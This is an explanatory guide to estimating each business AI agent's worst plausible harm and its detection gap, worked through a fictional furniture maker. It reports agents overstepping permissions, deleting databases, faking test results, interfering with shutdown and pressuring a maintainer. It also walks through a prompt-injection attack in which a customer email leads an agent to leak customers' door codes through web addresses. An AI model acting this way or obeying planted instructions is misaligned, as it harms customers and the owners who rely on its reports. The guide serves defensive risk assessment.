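# Finding each business AI agent's worst plausible harm and how quickly it would be noticed

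## The two questions and the terms they need

An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that chooses actions, such as sending email, paying invoices or changing code, and carries them out through tools. A company that runs agents can ask two questions about each one: what is the most harmful thing it could plausibly do, and how long would the company take to notice?

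In this fictional example, an AI agent pays a furniture maker's suppliers. It reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders, keeps the supplier records up to date and releases payments. The most harmful thing it could plausibly do is act on a forged email from the timber merchant, replace the merchant's bank details with a fraudster's, and then pay every genuine timber invoice into the wrong account, at about €10,000 a day. The firm would notice after about three weeks, when the merchant rings to ask for its money. The finance director has decided that the firm can bear a loss of €50,000 from one failure of this agent, and the fraud would reach that limit in five days. The firm can therefore work out, before any fraud happens, that it would notice more than two weeks too late.

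The answer to the first question is the worst plausible harm, which is the most serious outcome the agent could cause, with the access it has, by a credible route that someone can describe. Nobody needs to show that the forgery is likely, but bankrupting the firm does not count until somebody can give the steps that would lead to it.

### What an agent consists of

There is no consensus on the definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead lists common features: agents plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

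A language model by itself only produces text. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that a second piece of software, the harness, turns the model into an agent by connecting it to files, accounts and tools and determining which actions it can take. In the furniture maker's case, the model might write a request to pay invoice 4471. The harness passes the request to the payment program and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. Each function the harness offers, such as looking up an order, changing a supplier record or paying an invoice, is a tool.

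The payment program accepts only requests that come with a credential, which is a password, a key or a temporary token that identifies the sender and carries certain permissions. A valid credential may let an agent do things in a system that nobody has authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, distinguishes throughout between what a credential permits and what someone has authorised. The furniture maker presumably wanted its agent to correct a supplier's phone number now and then. If the same credential also permits changes to bank details, the agent can make those too, even if nobody intended it.

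The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain state in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the privileges a company gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent introduces. The answer to the first question, what worst harm an agent could plausibly cause, therefore comes from its tools and credentials rather than its job description. Those tools and credentials largely determine what OpenAI calls the agent's reachable surface.

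### How it differs from an employee and from fixed software

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent handle the same invoice job. All three handle a routine invoice well, but they differ when a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone. The conventional program stops because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal supports the invoice work and try to pay. If the vendor and amount are within its limits, the payment passes the checks and the company enters a contract that nobody there decided to sign.

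The comparison makes employees and fixed programs look slightly safer than they are. Clerks also fall for forged bank details, and a program with a wrong rule will apply it all night. But an auditor can read a fixed program's rules and work out in advance what it will do, and an employee works at human speed and can stop to ask when something looks odd. An agent chooses its own steps, as a person does, but works as fast as a program. Nobody can list its possible actions from a rulebook, which makes the first question harder to answer, and it can do a great deal before anyone looks, which makes the second more urgent.

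Harm done by an agent is also harder to notice than harm done by a person. IMDA points out that agents' speed makes it difficult to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. The records can also mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log records these actions under the trusted agent's own identity, so they look legitimate and are discovered late.

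### From the start of the harm to the repair

In such a failure, the harm starts, then somebody notices it, somebody stops it, and somebody repairs the damage. It helps to be precise about when each event happens.

The harm starts with the first wrong payment. The forged email and the change of bank details came earlier, but if a clerk catches either before money moves, the firm loses nothing.

A harm is noticed when someone able to act on it recognises it. The timber merchant's bookkeeper may spot the unpaid invoices after ten days, but the harm counts as noticed only when the bookkeeper's call reaches someone who can get the agent suspended. An alert in a mailbox that nobody reads does not count.

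Stopping a harm is a separate job from noticing it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, saw an agent mass-deleting her email, could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). A company usually has to do at least two things: end the agent's task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, while revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. The harm has stopped only when someone has done both and, at the furniture maker, when the bank has also cancelled any payments still in its queue.

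The last step is repair, such as recovering money, restoring files or correcting records. The calculations below include whether repair is possible, but not how long it takes.

The terms follow from these events. The right-hand column shows the furniture maker's figures, assuming the company needs one day to stop the agent.

| Term | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable loss | The amount of harm the organisation has decided in advance it can bear from one failure | €50,000 |
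| Available time | From the start of the harm until it exceeds the tolerable loss or nobody can undo it any more | 5 days |
| Response time | From noticing the harm to having stopped it | 1 day |
| Detection window | Available time minus response time: the latest moment at which noticing still helps | 4 days |
| Detection time | From the start of the harm until someone able to act recognises it | 21 days |
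| Detection gap | Detection time minus detection window | 17 days |

The gap is 21 − (5 − 1) = 17 days. It is positive, so the firm would notice too late. As a check, the payments stop on day 22, after 21 days to notice and one to respond, which is 17 days after the loss reached its limit on day 5. At €10,000 a day, the firm would lose €170,000 more than the finance director was ready to lose.

Some harms build up and others happen all at once, so the available time can end in two ways. The furniture maker can bear to lose the first few wrong payments for good, so its available time ends when the total exceeds the tolerable loss. But if an agent emails the customer database to a stranger, and that one email does more harm than the company can bear, the available time is close to zero. Subtracting any response time then gives a negative detection window, so no monitor is fast enough. Jeremy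 Crane, a company founder, was monitoring an agent when it deleted the company's data, but he could do nothing about it, according to *AI agents behaving badly* from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales.

### What the company decides from the answers

If the gap is negative by enough to allow for errors in the estimates, the agent may act alone. If it is positive, the company has to change one of the numbers or remove the harmful step from the agent's tasks.

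At the furniture maker, someone in finance could read a daily list of changed bank details. That would cut the detection time to about a day and the gap to minus three. A cap of €1,000 a day on payments to any supplier with new bank details would stretch the available time to 50 days, but the company would pay suppliers late whenever the change was genuine. Or a person could phone the merchant before new details take effect, using the number in the original contract because the agent can edit the one in the supplier record. The phone call is an approval, so the agent could no longer complete the harm by itself. It lowers what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision.

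IMDA describes a range of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing, perhaps with an audit afterwards. Observation alone is enough only where the gap is negative.

The same framework describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, decided this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

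This is close to the exercise described here, but the scoring leaves out how long a mistake would go unnoticed, and one of Dayos's examples suggests that this matters. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access granted to the wrong person, but can't undo what that person has already read, and a reviewer who checks only a cross-section may miss the grant.

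### Where the exercise comes from

Nobody seems to have invented this exercise, and no published standard appears to set it out. That fits the state of the field. In one adviser's experience, described in Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), companies have no agreed view of what appropriate oversight of agents looks like. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the relevant standards immature.

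Parts of the two questions already appear in published sources, though. Obsidian Security, a vendor, lists the worst thing an agent could do today among the questions that boards ask, and *Agent Blast Radius* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, asks much the same about each tool. The guide that OpenAI published in August 2026 comes closer. Its questions for assessing an agent include which outcomes are irreversible and which "would be difficult to detect after the fact", but the latter doesn't cover how long detection would take. *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, a short piece by the Columbia computer scientist Kaffes, includes both questions. It recommends working backward from what could go wrong and remarks that it might take hours or days to notice.

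Companies may find the second question, how quickly the harm would be noticed, harder to answer. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a WanAware survey in which about 90% of IT leaders were confident they could root out a rogue agent, but only 26% believed they could measure its impact within minutes. This is weak evidence at most, because WanAware sells monitoring software and measuring damage is different from noticing it.

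Finance has worried about the same problem for decades. In 1995 Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a British bank, with about £827 million of concealed trading losses. He ran the trading operation in Singapore and also the back office that recorded and settled his trades, so he controlled the records that might have exposed him. Observer's adviser concludes that no agent should control the only authoritative record of what it did. The technology publisher O'Reilly notes that trading firms separate those duties and also make traders take time off, because a fraud may surface while the person who keeps it going is away. Compulsory leave is in effect a way to detect fraud sooner. Without such a check, a fault can continue until an outside event, such as an investor's due diligence, forces someone to compare the books with reality.

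Safety engineering has methods for tracing how a system comes to do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend one of these methods, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for agents. It looks for danger in the interactions between components as well as in single faults. Engineers using an older technique, failure mode and effects analysis, already score how hard each fault is to detect.

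*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The detection gap is positive because the user takes longer to notice than the refund period, which is the available time. The paper's description of systems like GPT-4 as capable of only a limited range of real-world tasks is now dated. Its proposal that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first is still relevant. Similarly, in 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners prioritise human approval for actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse.

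## Listing the agents and choosing the worst plausible harm of each

The work starts with a list of every agent in the company. Only then can someone ask what harm each agent could do.

### Finding every agent

Many companies seem to have agents that their IT department doesn't know about. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 82% reported unknown agents. According to The Paypers, 41% had found them more than once, although 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents. Token Security, a vendor, commissioned the survey, so the percentages may be high, but the answers about where the agents turned up are still useful. The most common places were in-house scripts and automations (51%), language-model platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), online software with built-in automation (40%) and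 developer-built workflows (40%).

Looking for traces of agents works better than asking people to register them on a form, which will miss many of them because someone who wrote a script last year may not think of it as an agent. Every agent needs a language model, and somebody usually pays for it, so the accounts department can search for payments to model providers, including small charges on company cards. An agent that acts in the company's systems also needs a credential, and the administrator of the email, accounting or file-storage system can usually list the keys, accounts and outside apps that have access. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's own login won't appear in those lists, so it is still worth asking each team what it has automated.

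Suppose the furniture maker does this and finds an app connected to the company mailbox that nobody in the office recognises. It belongs to an agent that the customer service manager set up in the spring to summarise complaints and draft replies.

Vendors can also turn software that the company already uses into an agent. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change records or send data somewhere new. It advises companies to block the new functions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. The list therefore needs a line for every product with a built-in assistant, and someone has to read the release notes. Even when a vendor runs the agent, the company decides which data and how much authority to give it.

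Agents that nobody uses any more belong on the list too. Only 21% of the organisations in the January survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and an abandoned agent may keep its credentials for years. These entries are the easiest to deal with because the company can revoke the credentials.

It may be unclear whether a program counts as an agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, require a loop in which the software plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A program that sends each complaint to a model once and files the summary has no such loop. But if there is any doubt and the program can make payments or send, change or delete something, it makes sense to list it, since adding a line takes very little effort.

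### Naming an owner and listing what each agent can reach

Each agent needs an owner: one named person, not a team mailbox, who can restrict it or switch it off. For an agent inside software the company bought, the owner is probably whoever manages the people who use it. If nobody is willing to own an agent, the company should switch it off.

The owner then writes down the agent's tools, data, credentials and destinations. It helps to add who can give the agent text to read, because a model may treat outside text as an instruction. The list for the furniture maker's two agents might look like this.

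| | Invoice agent | Complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts | Customer service manager |
| Tools | Look up orders, edit supplier records, release payments | Search the customer database, draft emails, open web pages |
| Data | Invoices, orders, suppliers' bank details | Names, addresses and delivery notes of 12,000 customers, some with door codes |
| Credentials | An account in the payment program that can also change bank details | Read access to the whole database, draft access to the mailbox |
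| Outsiders who can put text in front of it | Anyone who emails an invoice | Anyone who writes to customer service or runs a web page it opens |
| Destinations | Any bank account in the supplier records | Customers' inboxes after approval, and any website |

A tool's name is a poor guide to what an agent can do with it. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) set out a framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency, that lists capabilities rather than tools. Examples include running code, carrying out business transactions and sending official communications. They point out that several search tools may all do the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets an agent read and change code. People outside IT, who often know best what would hurt the business, can also understand an inventory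 of capabilities more easily.

Khoo and Foo's team recommend that developers declare capabilities on a simple form and that a central team audit the answers. The audit is important because the form may understate an agent's access. The customer service manager would probably write that the complaints agent "reads the complaint and the order", but its credential gives access to all 12,000 records, and the list has to record that full access.

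### Measuring how far an agent can go

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface, listed in the table above, is the data and systems an agent can get to, the actions it can take and the outside destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the company's controls have taken effect. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can bring about without anyone else's decision.

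OpenAI's invoice agent, which tries to renew a document-signing subscription, shows how reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect differ. The reachable surface includes every payment the agent could technically request. A spending limit reduces the blast radius by ruling out large payments. But the renewal is below the limit and the vendor is approved, so the maximum completed effect is still a contract that binds the company. If somebody else has to approve new commitments, the maximum completed effect shrinks to paying routine invoices, though the reachable surface stays the same.

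OpenAI's other example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, like the furniture maker's complaints agent. It can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person approves every message before it goes out, the agent can no longer email a customer's details to a stranger by itself. But it has still read the details, and copies may remain in its memory, in logs or with the company that provides the model. Approving messages also doesn't block other ways of leaking data. The complaints agent can open web pages, which is enough to leak the database.

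Only controls that the agent cannot override reduce the damage it could do. A payment program that blocks changes to bank details is one such control, because it blocks them regardless of what the agent writes. An instruction forbidding those changes is not enough, because the agent may not follow it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

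The best place to look for an agent's worst plausible harm is usually its maximum completed effect, meaning the most it could complete overnight, when nobody is there to make decisions.

### How two harmless permissions combine

The complaints agent can read the customer database and open web pages, so it could leak customer data outside the company. Either ability seems harmless alone, because a leak requires both access to secret information and a way to send it out.

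A stranger emails customer service about a wobbly table. Further down, the email says that to process the claim, the assistant should look up other customers' delivery notes and open a certain web address with the details added at the end. The model has no reliable way to tell a customer's text from an instruction, so it may comply. If it does, the agent searches the database, adds a few customers' addresses and door codes to the web address and opens it. The stranger owns that website, and its log now contains the details. The agent can repeat this until it has gone through the whole database. The manager who approves outgoing emails won't see any of this, because the agent didn't send an email.

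OpenAI describes the general form of this combination as access to sensitive data plus a way to send something outside, and recommends that companies test combinations as well as single permissions. Such a combination can cause harm without an attacker. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Toxic combinations*, an imagined agent with access to confidential projections finds a rumour about an acquisition on the web and, trying to be thorough, writes a summary of both in a shared workspace with weak security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, ranks errors in selecting or running a tool as low impact but the chaining of tools as high impact.

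Checking every combination of permissions would take a long time, since an agent with ten permissions has 45 pairs. Most pairs are uninteresting, so the owner can begin by pairing each kind of confidential data with each way out of the company. The owner can also look for an agent that can both change a record and act on it, as the furniture maker's invoice agent can. Correcting suppliers' details and paying suppliers are both ordinary office work, but an agent that does both can redirect the money.

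### What kinds of harm have occurred

Collections of past incidents help an owner think of harms that an agent's permissions alone would not suggest. One of the most detailed is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security vendor Cyera. It draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database (a public archive), trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions among practitioners. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them. Their team then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases, 188 of them without any outside attacker. They sorted the incidents as follows.

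| Class | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 | Databases, files, code history and cloud resources |
| Weak access control | 59 | Agents that exceeded their permissions or got around safeguards, often without visible damage |
| Disruption | 30 | Outages, and robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers |
| Silent integrity failure | 23 | Invented records, faked test results, human work undone without notice |
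| Exposure | 22 | Customer records, passwords or source code in the wrong hands |
| Financial harm | 19 | Runaway bills and trading losses |

The numbers add up to 218 rather than 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some incidents may belong to two classes, or the table may include some that involved an attacker. Three of the financial cases are $47,000 bills for agents stuck in a loop, which could be a coincidence or three versions of one story. Some examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. In another, a chatbot's customer data was in a public database, so the agent may not have done anything.

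The ranking depends above all on what becomes public. Exposure makes up about a tenth of the incidents in the table, but it was the most common harm in the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey. Of the organisations that had had an incident, 61% reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial loss. Companies that leak their customers' data have good reasons to keep quiet, whereas programmers who lose files complain on GitHub. Halamish and Tokarev expect that such leaks are heavily underreported. The table is therefore not evidence that deletion is three times as likely as exposure.

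The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is much smaller. ITWeb reports that it has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deletions of files and databases, intrusions into computer systems, unauthorised financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. ITWeb doesn't give the number in each class or explain how the compilers gathered and checked the cases, so the database is of little use for comparing classes. Interference with shutdown is still worth adding to the list above, because it lengthens the response time for any other harm the agent does.

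Other collections show how much the counts depend on the method.

- *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew on the AI Incident Database and another public archive, which together held 3,754 records, and ended up with 695 incidents. It covers failures between agents and the people who use or encounter them.
- The Orca AI Incident Archive, which Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes, has 354 records, but 70 of them are about policy and 85 about research. Only 127 involve confirmed harm, and the archive classes just 25 as runaway agents.
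- Kumar and HN's team searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each of the remaining 487 records has a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person checked them all.

That last collection, the Agent Incident Registry, is the most useful for judging plausibility because it separates harm that someone suffered from harm that someone only demonstrated. The database deletion mentioned earlier counts as harm suffered. The demonstrations include one in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data, though nobody documented any harm to a customer. Of the 336 records in which a language-model agent or similar system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that this share is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident and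 the share depends heavily on how many research demonstrations the collection includes.

The records also leave out much that a company would want to know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public data exclude useful but sensitive information such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. The security company Manifold examined 59 incidents and found that only 24% of the disclosures fully gave the root cause and 12% the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* A company therefore often can't tell how closely the victim's setup resembled its own. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

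### Writing the harm as one sentence

"Data breach" and "reputational damage" are not yet answers to the question of what an agent could do. They don't tell anyone what to look for or what to restrict. The harm should be one sentence of the form: this agent, by this route, does this to these people or assets. For the furniture maker:

- The invoice agent, deceived by a forged email, replaces the timber merchant's bank details and pays about €10,000 a day of genuine invoices to a fraudster.
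- The complaints agent, following instructions in a customer's email, sends the addresses and door codes of up to 12,000 customers to a stranger's website.

Each part of the sentence is useful later. The route shows where a control could go. The action shows what a monitor would have to recognise. The people or assets, with a number if possible, show how large the loss could become and who might complain. If the owner can't fill in every part, the harm is still too vague to work with.

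Khoo and Foo's team use a similar form for their risk register. Each entry must start from an element of the system, such as a capability, include a way of failing, and lead to at least one hazard from a fixed list. One entry is "Overwriting or deleting database tables or files". It doesn't specify whose files these are, which is fine for a general register but not for a particular agent.

### Testing whether the harm is plausible

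A harm is plausible if it meets all three of these conditions: the agent has the access needed to cause it, there is a route from that access to the harm, and something similar has happened or somebody has shown it in a test.

The agent must actually have the access needed to cause the harm, regardless of the access described in the design documents. The simplest check is to log in to a test copy of the system with the agent's credential and try the action. The check should include other credentials the agent could find while working, such as a password in a file it can read.

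There are three main routes to harm. One is an honest mistake, such as when the agent misreads an invoice or a tool returns the wrong order. This route needs no attacker and is easy to neglect. The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of which caused actual harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, begin with an attacker, so a company that relied only on such tests would never look for honest mistakes.

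Another route is planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. Someone hides a command in an email, document or web page that the agent will read, as the stranger with the wobbly table did. This can happen wherever an outsider can supply text that the agent reads.

The remaining route is overstepping, where the agent does something nobody authorised in order to finish its task. OpenAI's subscription renewal is a mild case. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the investigators found no resulting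 harm. These runs show that agents can overstep, but the testers had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so the 10 in 122 figure can't be used to estimate how often a company's own agent would do so. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, but a security vendor, Zenity, commissioned the survey, and an agent can exceed its permissions in trivial ways.

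The third condition excludes harms that are merely conceivable. "Similar" should mean the same kind of action by the same kind of route, even if the industry or product differs.

The invoice agent's redirected payments pass the test. The agent's credential permits changes to bank details, and anyone can send it an email. Similar attacks have also happened. Fraudsters have long used forged bank details to deceive human clerks, and the attack on Copilot showed that an email can make an agent misuse its access. These cases are enough, even if no furniture maker is known to have lost money in exactly this way.

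The invoice agent couldn't plausibly delete all the firm's design drawings, because it has no access to them. They are on a workshop server that the agent's credential doesn't open, and the network blocks the connection. The administrator has tried both the credential and the connection, and neither worked. Deletion is the largest class of cases in Cyera's collection, and an agent with access might delete drawings it mistook for duplicates. The owner should therefore note why the harm was ruled out, because it becomes plausible as soon as someone lets the agent look up drawings to check an order.

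One weakness of this test is that a new kind of harm has no precedent. If the access and the route exist but nothing similar is on record, the company can try the attack by sending the forged email to a copy of the agent with invented data and no connection to real systems. Ghosh and Simkin's team did this on a large scale with NVIDIA's research assistant, recording 10,796 runs, most of them under attack. A small firm might manage twenty. If the attack succeeds in one of them, the condition is met. If it fails in all twenty, that is weak evidence that the harm is implausible, because the model may respond differently to the next email. For a very large harm, it would be safer to treat the condition as met anyway.

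### The largest harm and the one most likely to go unnoticed

Each agent needs two entries, one for the largest plausible harm and one for the plausible harm most likely to go unnoticed. These are quite different for the furniture maker's invoice agent.

The largest harm is the redirected timber payments, but these have a victim who will eventually complain.

The harm most likely to go unnoticed involves a supplier of varnish and glue who works under a yearly order and bills each delivery separately. The supplier also sends a monthly statement listing the same deliveries. Suppose the agent mistakes the lines of the statement for new invoices and pays them too, at an average of €1,000 a week. The payments go to the correct account of a genuine supplier and stay within the total of the yearly order. The supplier has little reason to report being paid twice. After 50 weeks the loss reaches €50,000,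 the most the finance director will accept, and quite possibly nobody has noticed.

If the firm had written down only the largest harm, it might have added a phone call to confirm new bank details and considered the agent safe. The call would not stop the double payments, because they involve no change of bank details.

The owner can find this second entry by asking who would complain, and when. People complain when they don't receive something they expect. They complain much less when a mistake benefits them, when they can't see it, or when the result looks like normal work. Cyera's class of silent integrity failures fits the last case, since an agent that invents records or reports that a failed test has passed appears to have done its job well. The 23 recorded cases are surely an undercount, because they include only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

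Sometimes the largest harm is also the hardest to notice. The leak of customers' door codes may be an example, since the customers have no way of knowing about it and the database looks the same afterwards. In such a case, the owner should enter the harm once, note that it is both the largest and the hardest to notice, and look for the next hardest to notice.

### Is this endless speculation?

The plausibility test usually ends the discussion of worst cases, because whoever proposes a harm has to name the permission that would allow it and describe the route, and an administrator can check both. Without the test, many such meetings go on and on, because people can always imagine something worse.

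The framework by Khoo and colleagues illustrates how much filtering can shorten a list of risks. They advise keeping only risks supported by research or industry cases, then scoring each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood and dropping those below a threshold. This reduces 38 applicable risks to 10 for a hypothetical research agent, and 48 to 25 for a hypothetical agent that builds web apps. More risks remain in the second example partly because the imagined company is more cautious and sets a lower threshold. Because the companies are invented, the examples show only that filtering can make the list manageable, not that it keeps the right risks.

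A filter of this kind could remove the harm that this exercise is meant to find. The research agent's risks must score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood to pass, so a catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would be excluded. The test here has no likelihood threshold beyond plausibility, because its purpose is to find out whether the company would notice a severe failure in time, and a rare failure may be just as hard to notice as a common one.

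Two entries per agent will miss some harms. There may be a third that is smaller than the largest and easier to notice than the quietest, but too fast for anyone to stop. If the owner knows of a harm that would need a different control, it deserves its own entry. Otherwise two seems a reasonable compromise, because a company with 40 agents already has 80 entries to work through and is less likely to finish a longer list.

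### Harms that cross several agents

A more serious objection is that listing harms agent by agent misses those that need more than one agent. Suppose the furniture maker's payment program pays an invoice only if it matches an existing order. The invoice agent can't create orders, so this protects the firm from invoices for things it never bought. The firm then adds a purchasing agent that places orders when stock runs low. This agent can't pay anyone, so its entry in the list looks harmless too. But a fraudster could now email a fake price list that leads the purchasing agent to order varnish from a company that doesn't exist, then send an invoice. The invoice agent would find a matching order and pay, as it is supposed to, and neither agent would have exceeded its permissions.

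Khoo, Foo and Lee say that risks from interacting capabilities may remain after all controls are in place, but the inventory can reveal many of these risks within one company. For each agent, the owner compares the places it can write to with the places other agents read from. The purchasing agent writes orders and the invoice agent reads them, so the two form a chain. The company should treat the chain as one further agent, with the combined permissions of both, a single owner and two entries of its own. The usual links are shared folders, databases and mailboxes. This comparison catches cases where one agent's output becomes another's instructions, but it can miss indirect effects, such as two agents using up the same budget.

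The method doesn't work for agents outside the company. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive situation, the company can apply fewer of the possible controls. If the timber merchant's sales agent negotiates with the furniture maker's purchasing agent, the furniture maker can't inspect the sales agent's permissions.

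Some harms of this kind arise from how agents react to each other, with no single agent at fault. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites two examples. In the German fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to each other until prices rose without any agreement. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems did the same, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. Inspecting any one of these programs might have revealed nothing wrong with it. They were not language-model agents, but the problem would be the same.

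A company can't list such harms with much confidence, but it can write an entry for its own side, such as "the purchasing agent, reacting to a supplier's pricing agent, agrees to ever higher prices for timber", and work out how much it would lose before anyone noticed. A single company's list is not enough for harms that fall on the whole market.

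## How much time there is before the harm is done

The next step is to work out how much time there is before each harm on the list is done. That depends first on how the harm unfolds.

### Three shapes of harm

Some harms are immediate and irreversible, such as the leak of a customer list or the deletion of files that have no backup. Noticing such a harm comes too late to prevent it, but can help the business prevent a repeat and limit the consequences. If the furniture maker learns within a day that a stranger has some customers' door codes, it can tell those customers to change them before anyone uses them to break in. A burglary would be a separate harm with its own available time, and may need a separate calculation.

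Other harms, such as wrong refunds or duplicate payments, grow steadily. Noticing them prevents further losses, though it doesn't recover the money already lost.

Finally, some harms are reversible until a known moment. If a wrong payment has to wait for the bank's evening run, a company that notices it in the afternoon can save the whole amount, but may recover nothing if it notices even a minute after the bank has released the money.

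| Shape | Example | Available time | What noticing can still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete at once | A disclosure, or a deletion without backup | None | Prevent a repetition, limit the consequences |
| Growing steadily | Wrong refunds | Until the total reaches the tolerable loss | Prevent the rest of the loss |
| Reversible until a known moment | A payment the bank has not yet released | Until that moment | Prevent the whole loss, if someone acts in time |

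When a harm is complete at once, the company has to prevent it, either by denying the agent the permission or by requiring someone else to approve the action first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model that splits an agent's harm into a reversible and an irreversible part. In the model, neither catching harmful actions nor being able to undo harm can replace prevention for the irreversible part. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but a company with a good monitor can easily forget it.

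How quickly an action does harm can depend on how the agent carries it out. Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was monitoring an agent when it deleted his company's data. By his account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab reproduces the request, which is one short command with the identifier of the storage volume to delete.

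According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent through the programming interface took effect immediately. The agent used the programming interface, so there was no time to undo the deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to those deletions too.

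Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but only after a 30-hour outage. Other companies shouldn't count on such a recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread, an employee told another customer that deletion through the programming interface was permanent. An owner should treat a harm as reversible only if someone has written down how to undo it and tested the steps.

When a deadline falls at a fixed time of day, the time left to notice a mistake depends on when the agent acts, so the owner should calculate with the shortest interval that could plausibly occur. Suppose the furniture maker's bank releases payments at 5 p.m. and cancelling one takes 45 minutes. If the agent submits a wrong payment at 2 p.m., someone has to notice by 4:15. If it submits the payment at 4:50, only ten minutes remain, which is too little time to cancel it. Railway's 48 hours don't have this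 problem because they begin with the deletion.

The time available also depends on how much harm the company can bear. Suppose the furniture maker's complaints agent leaks five customers' details with each web address it opens, and opens one every ten seconds. It would leak 30 customers' details a minute and take nearly seven hours to leak the whole database of 12,000. If the firm could bear a leak affecting 300 customers, it would have ten minutes. If it can't bear any leak, the harm is done as soon as the agent opens the first address.

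### Deriving the detection window

When a harm grows steadily, the final loss is the rate of harm multiplied by the time until the agent stops. That time consists of the detection time and the response time:

loss = rate × (detection time + response time)

The loss must not exceed the tolerable loss. Solving for the longest detection time that satisfies this gives the detection window:

detection window = (tolerable loss ÷ rate) − response time

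The term in brackets is the available time. If a harm can be reversed until a known moment, the time until that moment replaces this term.

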